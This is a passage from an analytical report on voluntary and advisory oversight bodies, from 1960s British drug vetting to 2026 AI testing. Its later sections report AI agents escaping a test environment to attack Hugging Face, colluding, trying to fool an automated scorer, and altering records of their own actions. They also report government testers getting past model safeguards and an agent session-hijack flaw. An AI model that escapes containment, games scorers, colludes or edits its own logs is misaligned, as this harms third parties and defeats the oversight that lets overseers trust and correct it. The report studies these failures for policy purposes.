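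A company sent the committee its data on the drug's chemistry and its effects on animals and people. The committee ruled once before trials on patients and again before sale. Its members were mainly practising doctors who worked part-time, supported by a small full-time staff, most of whom had worked in industry. If something in a submission looked wrong, staff often simply telephoned the company's medical director. The final ruling took less than three months on average, according to The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970), an opinion column in favour of keeping the scheme.

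### What the Dunlop Committee refused

The committee received 791 new submissions in 1968, 848 in 1969 and 714 in 1970, according to Hansard (1972). About nine in ten of the 1969 and 1970 submissions were new versions or mixtures of established drugs. Hansard's *Drugs Committee on Safety* gives the outcomes for this group.

| Outcome | 1969 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 633 | 425 |
| Rejected | 31 | 55 |
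| Withdrawn by the company | 29 | 21 |
| Stalled, usually for lack of evidence (in 1970, also those awaiting a decision) | 75 | 88 |

In 1969 the committee formally rejected only 4% of these products, but about 18% failed to get through. Wilson explains that a company that could not satisfy the committee usually withdrew its submission. The table does not cover drugs with new active ingredients, which probably posed the greatest risk of unexpected harm.

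Companies nearly always kept their promise. By February 1965 the committee had rejected ten new drugs, and the health minister, Kenneth Robinson, said it had no evidence that any of them had gone on sale (Hansard, 1965). That July he reported that five companies had each apparently marketed a drug without clearance, and he attributed all five cases to misunderstanding. The committee later cleared three of the drugs, and the other two were no longer on sale (Hansard, 1965). These figures include only the breaches that somebody noticed, but a company would have found it hard to promote a drug to thousands of doctors without the committee hearing about it.

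Robinson refused to name the five companies, saying this would be "invidious", and the committee did not normally reveal which drugs were submitted to it. So its influence, unlike that of OSHA's press releases, did not depend on embarrassing companies in public. In the model of why companies follow advice, the public was fairly unlikely to learn of a refusal, but the government was very likely to.

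The committee also had a good record with drugs already on sale. In March 1972 the government told Parliament that over the previous five years companies had accepted every recommendation to restrict sales, add a warning or change the conditions for which doctors should use a product. But neither the committee nor its successor had asked for the complete withdrawal of any product referred to them, so this record is weak evidence of how companies would have responded to the most expensive request. Companies did withdraw some products after informal talks, but the government had no count of them.

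### Yellow Cards and missed dangers

In 1964 the committee began asking doctors and dentists to report suspected side effects on yellow reply-paid cards. The Yellow Card scheme still exists. During 1969 and 1970 the committee received 792 reports about products it had cleared since 1967 that contained a new active ingredient. The reports helped the committee decide where to investigate, though they could not prove that a drug had caused the harm. In December 1969, after studying reports of blood clots in women who took contraceptive pills, the committee advised doctors to prescribe pills with less oestrogen.

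Asthma provides the best evidence that the committee saved lives. Deaths from asthma in England and Wales rose steeply in the early 1960s, when many patients began using pressurised inhalers. In June 1967 the committee warned doctors against overuse, and the following year the government restricted the inhalers to prescription. Deaths fell sharply over the same few years. The timing fits the warning well, but medical journals had already publicised the danger, and researchers have continued to argue about how many deaths the inhalers caused. Other researchers had noticed the rise in the national death statistics, so the Yellow Cards contributed little.

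The Spectator's column claimed in November 1970 that the committee had not made "a single important boob". Earlier that year, practolol, a heart drug made by ICI, had gone on sale in Britain. It damaged some patients' eyes, blinding a few, and caused other serious injuries. Doctors took about four years to make the connection. Once an eye specialist had described the problem, they sent in Yellow Cards about many earlier cases. By then a licensing authority with full legal powers had replaced the voluntary scheme, and it had missed the danger too. The reporting system depended on doctors suspecting the drug, and legal power over manufacturers did not help with that.

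The committee also had a narrower task than a modern regulator. In November 1970 the FDA announced plans to withdraw approval from 369 products, many of which lacked good evidence that they worked. According to Hansard (1971), the Dunlop Committee found 90 identical or very similar products on sale in Britain and left them there, because it considered effectiveness only where it affected safety. This was a considerable gap, because a patient who takes a harmless but useless drug may go without one that works.

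### Why manufacturers complied

The companies had just seen thalidomide ruin a competitor's reputation, and an outside review might save them from a similar mistake. Wilson wrote that they also knew legislation would follow if the scheme broke down, and that "this is the last thing they want".

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the government had already said in 1963 that it was preparing legislation. Robinson confirmed in 1966 that a law would come when Parliament had time, according to Hansard (1966). Companies could not prevent a law by behaving well, but they could hope for a later and milder one, which is roughly what they got. Compulsory licensing did not begin until September 1971, more than seven years after the committee started work, and ministers promised to run it as flexibly as the voluntary scheme.

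The National Health Service (NHS) probably mattered too, because it paid for most of British patients' prescription drugs. If the health ministry had told NHS doctors that a drug lacked the committee's approval, the manufacturer could have lost most of its home market. The ministry had already shown it was willing to upset the industry in 1961, when it used a provision of patent law to buy cheaper copies of an antibiotic for NHS hospitals without the patent holder's consent. Both magazine columns emphasise legislation and do not mention the NHS as a buyer, so it is hard to say how much weight managers gave to its buying power.

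The Dunlop Committee is therefore one of the best examples of an oversight body that worked without legal powers, but it worked for a limited time in an industry that knew a law was coming. AI developers have made similar promises to let outsiders test their models, but those that doubt a law will follow have less reason to keep them when a test threatens to delay a valuable product. A government that buys a lot of AI services could partly make up for this by refusing to buy untested models, though it would need to account for a far larger share of developers' sales than any one government is likely to.

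### The Medicines Act

When Robinson presented the Medicines Bill in 1968, he warmly praised the voluntary scheme and did not claim that it had failed, according to Hansard's *Medicines Bill*. He quoted the committee's report for 1965, in which the committee said that its lack of legal powers had not hampered it, because manufacturers had cooperated, but that the law should make the arrangements permanent.

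There were practical reasons to replace the voluntary scheme. A promise by today's companies does not bind new companies, or the same companies under new managers, and the committee could not compel a company that refused to cooperate. The government also wanted to control matters outside the committee's remit, including how companies made, labelled and advertised medicines. There may have been a political motive too, since The Spectator's column says that Robinson had attacked the scheme before he took office and felt bound to replace it.

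The Act gave ministers the power to license medicines but kept the expert advisers. Ministers had to consult a committee before refusing a licence on grounds of safety, quality or effectiveness. Companies also gained legal rights they had lacked under the voluntary scheme. They could answer the committee's objections before it gave its advice, take their case to a second body within 28 days, and go to the High Court if ministers exceeded their powers.

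Robinson hoped that companies and officials would go on settling things by telephone, but protections such as hearings and deadlines make that harder. There was enough frustration with the system for Hartley and Maynard (1982) to discuss a return to voluntary approval. Two years earlier, they had reported delays to clinical trials in a survey, and the government had since shortened the delays by exempting suitable trials from the full procedure. The Office of Health Economics, which the drug industry had founded, published their work, and the industry had an interest in lighter rules. But the delays were real, and patients are among those harmed when a useful drug arrives late.

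### Negotiating over Vioxx

From 1938 the FDA could refuse to approve a new drug, but it had much less power over a drug it had already approved. If new evidence of danger appeared, it could start the slow legal process of withdrawing approval, which would also take the drug away from patients who benefited from it. For anything milder, such as a stronger warning on the label, it generally had to negotiate. Braithwaite identified this problem in regulators that have a severe sanction but no milder ones.

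The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. In 2000 Merck gave the agency the results of a trial with about 8,000 patients, in which those on Vioxx had at least four times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The label did not change until April 2002, almost two years after the FDA received the results, and the new information appeared in a less prominent place than the agency had wanted. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told senators in 2005 that the agency could not dictate a label's wording.

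Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it than among those taking a placebo. An earlier warning would probably have helped some patients, though it is easy to exaggerate how many. Vioxx still brought in about $2.5 billion a year after its label changed in 2002, so a lot of doctors evidently kept prescribing it.

The agency had a similar problem with the further studies that companies often promised when it approved a drug. In most cases it could not compel companies to carry them out. In September 2005 it had 1,231 such commitments open for drugs, and companies had not begun 797 of them, or 65%. Not all of the 797 were late, because some were not yet due. By the time a study was late, the company was already selling the drug and had little to gain from a trial that might reveal a new danger.

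In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require safety studies after approval, order label changes, and fine companies that disobeyed. A company now has 30 days to propose a new label or explain why none is needed. If the company and the FDA still disagree after a short period of talks, the agency can issue an order. Most label changes still result from discussion, but companies can no longer gain much by prolonging it.

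The new power over studies did not get them finished promptly. Woloshin and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2017) followed studies that the FDA had requested or required in 2009 and 2010. Five or six years later, companies had finished just over half of them and had not started about a fifth. People who want an FDA for AI are mostly thinking of the power to refuse a release. But developers learn a lot about a model after people start using it, so the powers that apply after release may matter just as much.

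### Fines for unreported trials

The 2007 law also required the sponsors of many clinical trials, including universities as well as companies, to post their results on a public website, normally within a year of the trial's end. It allowed the FDA to fine sponsors up to $10,000 a day for not complying, and that limit has since risen with inflation.

At first most sponsors missed the deadline. Anderson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015 that only 13% of 13,327 trials that probably fell under the law had posted results within a year. After clearer rules took effect in 2017, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. They wrote in *The Lancet* in 2020 that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all, which left more than 1,500 without results. The two studies selected trials differently, so the increase is only approximate.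 It came without any fines, which suggests that the clearer rules helped, perhaps along with a public website that Goldacre's team had launched to name late sponsors.

A sponsor that is a year late could in theory owe $3.65 million. If it estimates the chance of a fine at one in 10,000, the expected cost is $365, which is less than the staff time needed to prepare the results would cost. The FDA did not issue its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021. By the end of 2024, more than 17 years after Congress authorised the fines, it had sent only a handful and had not fined anyone.

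Drug companies in the 1960s kept a non-binding promise much more reliably than these sponsors obeyed a law. The comparison somewhat favours the Dunlop Committee, because companies had to deal with the committee before they could sell a product, whereas a sponsor gains little by reporting an old trial. But it shows that a legal penalty achieves little if nobody expects it to be enforced.

The FDA has had more success with individual warnings. Before it issues a formal notice, it writes to the sponsor privately, naming the trial and mentioning the possible fine. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross reported in *JAMA* in 2021 that most sponsors who received such a letter then submitted the missing results, typically within weeks. The fine was already in the law, but sponsors learned from the letter that the agency had noticed. The FDA had sent only a few dozen of these letters by then, even though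 each required little more than finding a late trial and writing to its sponsor.

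## How advisory bodies lose their access, members or existence

The FDA had the power to fine late sponsors and did not use it. An advisory body can keep its legal powers but lose the means to use them, because someone else usually holds the documents it needs, appoints its members and sets its budget. In recent years, American officials have used or tried to use all three kinds of control against advisory bodies.

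### Access to the weapons plants

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) depends on the Department of Energy for most of its information about nuclear weapons plants. In May 2018 the Department issued Order 140.1, which changed how its staff and contractors dealt with the Board. The order allowed officials to withhold documents about decisions they had not yet made, the stage at which safety advice is easiest to follow.

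GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some of these restrictions had no legal basis and that parts of the order conflicted with the Board's founding statute. By then, Congress had amended the statute in the defence act for 2020. The Secretary of Energy must now provide "prompt and unfettered access" to any facilities, people and information the Board considers necessary, so the Department no longer decides what the Board needs to see. Congress also added the safety of employees and contractors to the Board's mission, which should have settled the dispute over tritium workers, but the Department still avoided it in its report the following June.

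The Department replaced the order in June 2020, two years after issuing it. Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020) reported that the new version did not resolve every concern, but the change seems to have worked for a while. In the first half of 2022, the Department did not refuse the Board access to any records or staff, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE green-lighted DNFSB access to nuclear sites in first half of 2022* (2022).

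In January 2026 the Board told Congress that the Department had not formally denied it anything but was slow to respond. In July it complained again, in a letter signed by its member Patricia Lee, and enclosed a report listing material that the Department had still not provided. Delay is harder to report to Congress than refusal, because a slow reply might be obstruction or just a shortage of staff. A fixed deadline for each request and a public log of missed deadlines would make it easier to tell which.

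Lee was by then the only member of a board that should have five, according to Exchange Monitor (2026). She could still write to Congress, but the Board needs three members for a quorum, so it could not vote on a new recommendation in the ordinary way.

### A narrower role for the reactor committee

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to cut the staff and functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires. He also told the committee to concentrate on novel or noteworthy questions. Congress made the committee's reviews of reactor applications compulsory in 1957, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the minimum is fairly high.

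There is a reasonable case for the change, since part-time experts add little by reviewing the tenth copy of a design they have already approved. But someone has to decide in advance what is noteworthy, and few people would have included the zirconium liner that blocked the Fermi reactor's coolant.

### Removals from the NTSB

By law, a president may remove a member of the NTSB only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In May 2025 President Trump removed Alvin Brown, whose term ran until the end of 2026, without giving a cause, according to the complaint summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Deleeuw*. John DeLeeuw took Brown's seat in March 2026.

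That month the White House also fired Todd Inman, a Republican member. *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’* (Funk, 2026) reported that the White House alleged misconduct involving alcohol, which Inman denied. The Board had more than 1,000 open investigations at the time.

Brown sued, but the Supreme Court changed the law before a judge decided his case. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the justices held by six votes to three that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. On 31 October, Judge Dabney Friedrich applied the ruling to the NTSB and dismissed Brown's two suits. She also rejected his claim that the president had removed him because he is Black.

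Fixed terms therefore gave the NTSB's members much less protection than the law seemed to provide. The party-balance rule did not prevent the removals either. It normally gives the president's party three of the five seats, and after Inman's removal and DeLeeuw's arrival each party held two, according to San Mateo Daily Journal (2026). The president could then fill the vacancy with another Republican.

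So far there is little sign that the removals have made the Board timid. In January 2026 it blamed the Washington collision largely on the FAA. In September it called the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations from that investigation unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). One of the 11 asked the FAA to require cockpit equipment that, according to the Board's chair, could have warned the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the collision. But the Board has criticised the FAA for decades, so this is only weak evidence of what its members would write about a subject on which the president had strong views.

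A more immediate danger is that the Board will lose its quorum, the three members it needs to hold a vote. The vice chairman's retirement was due to leave it with exactly three on 2 October unless a replacement arrived first, according to *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026). If each member had a 10% chance of leaving during the year and nobody who left was replaced, a board that started with five members would have about a 99% chance of still having at least three at the end of the year, but a board that started with three would have only a 73% chance. Without a quorum, the staff can still examine wreckage, but the members cannot vote on a probable cause.

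### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members and chose replacements. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued.

On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had probably broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees to be balanced. Murphy described some of the new members as "distinctly unqualified". He suspended 13 appointments and the new committee's votes, including one that weakened the advice to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B. He also blocked a cut in the number of vaccines that the CDC recommends for all children.

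The government appealed only the part of the order about the appointments. According to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026), its lawyer argued at a hearing on 6 October that the order had left the committee unable to meet, and the chief judge said that Murphy had not explained the legal basis for blocking the members. The committee had not met since March. At the end of October the health department invited nominations for new members, with a deadline of 31 December, according to Demasi's *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP*.

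Administrations have replaced advisers before. Malone and Malone point out in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that the Biden administration removed the members of two Environmental Protection Agency scientific committees in 2021 and that a court let the new appointments stand. Robert Malone has an interest in the argument, because Kennedy had appointed him to the vaccine committee, but the precedent is real. It suggests that the law gives advisers little protection from dismissal itself. The medical groups succeeded, at least for a time, because they could challenge the balance and expertise of the replacements.

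Their success stopped the new members' advice from taking effect, but it could not produce a working committee, and other laws depend on the committee's advice. Insurers generally have to cover a vaccine only after the committee recommends it, and in some states pharmacists cannot give it without a recommendation. The FDA approved a new Moderna flu vaccine in August 2026. If the committee does not recommend it by the end of the year, insurers will not have to cover it until at least January 2029, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*.

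Giving legal effect to a committee's advice makes the committee more influential, but it also makes control of its membership more valuable and the loss of its quorum more harmful. If an AI law let a model go on sale only after a favourable expert report, a lack of experts to write one would keep new models off the market unless the law provided for that situation.

Some of the committee's audience had already turned to other sources. In 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule, which differed from the government's, and several states began to rely on other medical advice. Kennedy could not make doctors trust the members he appointed as they had trusted their predecessors.

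### Abolition by reorganisation and by budget

Congress created an Air Safety Board in 1938 to investigate accidents and recommend changes. It investigated independently, although it sat inside the agency that regulated aviation. President Franklin Roosevelt abolished it in 1940 under a law that let him reorganise agencies unless both houses of Congress objected. Its work passed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also made the safety rules and so might have to investigate its own mistakes.

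American airlines had no fatal accident from late March 1939 until the end of August 1940, when a crash near Lovettsville, Virginia, killed all 25 people on board, including a senator. The Air Safety Board had closed two months earlier. The crash came far too soon after the closure to show that abolishing the Board caused it, and the long period without deaths is similarly weak evidence that the Board had made flying safer.

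The Chemical Safety Board has so far survived similar attempts. It investigates explosions and leaks at chemical plants and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone. The White House proposed closing it in the 2026 budget, arguing that it duplicated work by the Environmental Protection Agency and OSHA (Chemistry World, *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration*). The president could not dissolve the Board himself because the Clean Air Act establishes it, so he had to ask Congress to stop funding it (Chemical Facility Security News, 2025).

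President Trump's budget was his fifth to propose eliminating the Chemical Safety Board, but Congress refused. In January 2026 it gave the Board $14 million, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The money lasted only until 30 September. Having a separate budget line did not make the Board secure, because Congress has to renew the funding every year, and an earlier House version of the bill would have cut that funding to $8.2 million.

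The Board's most useful supporters may have been the companies it investigated. The American Chemistry Council, which ran the Responsible Care programme under its earlier name, said "We value the work of the CSB and want to see it continue," according to The Spokesman-Review. Chemical companies may support the Board partly because they can learn from a competitor's explosion and partly because the Board cannot punish them. An AI body that investigated accidents without assigning penalties might win similar support from developers.

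### The Cyber Safety Review Board

No statute protected the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following year with officials and private experts as members. It was supposed to investigate major hacks roughly as the NTSB investigates crashes, but it could not issue subpoenas, so it had to ask companies to provide evidence voluntarily. In 2023 the administration asked Congress to establish the Board in law and give it subpoena power, but Congress did not.

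The Board also had less freedom than the NTSB to choose its subjects. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had breached several federal departments, including Homeland Security. The Board instead examined a flaw in widely used software and never reviewed SolarWinds. It sat within Homeland Security, and a body may find it awkward to investigate an attack on its own department.

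The Board's best work was its review of a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. Microsoft cooperated with the review, but the April 2024 report still blamed the intrusion on a "cascade" of avoidable errors and called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had also published a blog post giving a probable explanation for the theft of the key. It privately told the Board in November 2023 that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

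The Board never learned how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft did not know. A subpoena would not have helped, though it might with a less cooperative company. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. It had good commercial reasons to respond, since the federal government is a very large customer and the report was front-page news. In the model of why companies follow advice, K and d were both high.

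By the end of 2024 the Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into nine American telecommunications companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting secretary of homeland security ended the membership of everyone on the department's advisory committees. In his memo, he cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Hacker News' *DHS Advisory Committee Memberships* (2025). The memo left the Board with no members to finish the Salt Typhoon inquiry, though it did not formally abolish the Board.

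The memo covered every committee in the department, so it is not evidence that Microsoft or the telecommunications companies had the Board removed. People disagree about how unusual the dismissals were. A former adviser to the department wrote in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that they contradicted the way such committees had worked, while the Malones note that the Biden administration had also dismissed the department's main advisory council. General advisers can usually leave between meetings without much harm, but investigators who leave in the middle of a case take with them what they have learned and the trust of the people they have interviewed.

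A statute could have helped the Cyber Safety Review Board by requiring the department to appoint successors within a set time and publish a report on any inquiry already under way. The boards that members of Congress proposed in the autumn of 2026 would have a firmer legal basis if their bills passed, but a president could still leave the seats empty. An AI testing centre created only by a department's decision would be as easy to close as the Cyber Safety Review Board was.

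### Regulators lose their members too

Enforcement power would not have prevented most of these losses. President Trump also removed members of the FTC, the National Labor Relations Board and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and in June 2025 he fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. All four agencies can impose or seek legal penalties. The Supreme Court did not let Trump fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court held, on the day of the FTC ruling, that the administration had failed to let her argue her case before firing her.

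Courts might be more willing to protect the members of a purely advisory body from dismissal. The justices declined to define the limits of executive power, as Mayer Brown (2026) noted, so a later court could still decide that a body which only investigates and advises does not exercise it. Judge Friedrich's ruling makes that less likely, but the NTSB also decides appeals over pilots' licences. If courts decided that this role distinguishes the NTSB from a purely advisory body, giving an AI oversight body the power to decide cases could remove its members' protection from dismissal.

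An advisory body has less protection after a purge than a regulator does. A regulator's existing rules still bind companies, and a court can sometimes order the agency to carry out a duty that Congress gave it. Companies and the public can ignore an advisory body's advice if they stop trusting its members. INPO has the advantage, as a private body, that no president can dismiss its inspectors, but the utilities that fund it could weaken it. If several institutions shared the appointments and funding of an AI body, it would be harder for any one of them to disable it, as long as a vacancy left by one did not stop the others' appointees from working.

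## AI oversight without enforcement power: the record so far

Two government bodies already test frontier AI models, and neither had a statute protecting it when it began. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the science department, and its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* still urged Congress to give the American centre "formal authorization".

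Both bodies get access to models by voluntary agreement, so a developer can decline. At the end of June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to share its models, according to The New York Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. CAISSI's budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. INPO spent about ten times CAISSI's budget in 2011 to inspect American nuclear plants.

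### What government testers have changed

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what government testers had found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the American centre discovered in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then found that combining them with another kind of attack could let somebody take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

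The UK institute spent the summer of 2025 testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it access to unreleased prototypes, to versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and to the internal reasoning of the systems that monitor users. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed its product in response to some of them, and in other cases retrained its monitoring systems or changed how it enforced its policies.

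Testers from the two governments also found several ways around Anthropic's safeguards. One was serious enough that the company restructured the safeguards instead of patching that weakness alone, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

These accounts are good evidence that an outside body can learn things a developer has missed, but weaker evidence that it can persuade the developer to act. Most of the fixes were probably cheap, and an AI company doesn't want strangers hijacking its customers' accounts, so C was low and A was high in the model of why companies follow advice. The companies also chose which findings to describe. Neither account includes a case of testers advising against a release, so we can learn little from them about what a developer would do if advised to delay a product worth billions of dollars.

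Some evidence suggests that the UK institute's work made misuse harder. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past all of OpenAI's safeguards, and they set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account. This result is useful, but it covers only the attacks the testers tried.

Good access also doesn't guarantee that a test measures the right thing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that earlier methods would check only whether an AI agent had booked the correct flight, and could miss a serious mistake it made while booking. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings.

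### An American tester that stopped publishing

In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the American centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on model testing. They had already made it take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models internally. In August members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped, but the centre had not resumed them by November.

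The centre's leadership was also unstable. In April the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign a few days after he started. His replacement left within months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has also served as acting director since then.

In October a plan emerged to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. On 8 November AP reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP relied on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

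Some people think the change could help CAISSI, because an office close to the president may get more attention and money. Critics worry that officials will soften or withhold findings that displease the industry. Both outcomes are possible. INPO's private grades matter partly because an insurer and a regulator learn of its concerns, but CAISSI's unpublished findings go mainly to an administration that also wants American companies to win the AI race. Jay Clayton, whom President Trump chose to lead his AI task force, has said that "the risk of not being first is high."

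OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's role and asked for more funding for it. Chemical companies defended the Chemical Safety Board in a similar way, possibly for the same reasons.

### The export order against Anthropic

The American government has also shown that it can restrict AI models. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models without a licence. His letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers that evening.

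Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and called the order disproportionate. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both explanations concern security flaws, and neither supports the idea that the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing to give it unrestricted access to the models. The company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its AI led to a separate measure in March.

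The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. In return Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke these commitments.

That month OpenAI also postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered it only to a small group of vetted partners. The delay was expensive, but OpenAI's compliance isn't clear evidence that advice works without penalties, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In the model, the order raised S for every American developer, so their cooperation since then can't be credited to persuasion alone.

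The order was also crude. Lutnick's first known step was a restriction that took two products off the market worldwide for more than two weeks, rather than one of the milder sanctions Braithwaite describes.

### What outsiders could see at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

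OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI let them question staff and read more than a thousand complete transcripts, including the agents' reasoning.

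Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, although many journalists had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. The difference matters because a company that thinks its agents were only trying to get the answers might just hide the answers better.

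The agents had also tampered with small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the team assessed. The changes were minor and apparently aimed at the scorer, but they pose an unusual problem for investigators because the agents could alter the record of their own actions, whereas an aircraft cannot edit its flight recorder.

The company under investigation had a good deal of control over the review:

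- It limited the review mostly to events between 7 and 13 July. Earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were all out of scope.
- It could remove any non-public information, apart from a general description of the scope and terms.
- It commented on drafts, and the reviewers made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

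The reviewers state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is a valuable safeguard because it tells readers whether the reviewers think the redactions mislead, but it can't make up for the narrow scope. An NTSB investigator who could examine only an aircraft's last week of service might explain the crash perfectly and never learn that a factory had left out four bolts. METR has since said that a thorough investigation would need to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

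OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring and the isolation of models during tests. It drew partly on the outside review for its own report, so the reviewers may have influenced these changes. But an internal alert and Hugging Face's disclosure had already exposed the weaknesses, and the reviewers did not assess the remedies. Nobody can yet say whether the changes have made another attack less likely.

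The terms of METR's other work vary. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published, according to METR (2026). In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions but that "we redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, since faster development is the danger METR was warning about. But the redactions leave readers unable to check the work, and a regulator or second evaluator with access to the full report could check it for them.

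Outside testing can create its own risks. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external partners had found incidents in which its models exceeded a test's intended limits. An AI oversight body that runs dangerous models will therefore need secure facilities, which are hard to afford on a budget like CAISSI's.

### A pause that OpenAI's own observations prompted

Some changes came from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained to work on problems for long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, retrained the model and began monitoring whole sequences of its actions before restoring limited access.

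A pause is more disruptive than fixing a software flaw, but OpenAI does not attribute this one to an outside tester, so it should not be counted as a success for external oversight. The pause also does not show that internal testing is enough, because the company noticed these failures only after it had started using the model, and it missed the attack on Hugging Face for a week.

The case does suggest that an outside body could ask for access to a company's internal incident reports. A tester with that access would learn more than one that only runs its own experiments. Staff who use a new model every day will see failures that a visiting tester never sees, much as the General Electric engineers at Peach Bottom saw operators whom INPO's inspectors had missed.

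### How companies have kept earlier promises

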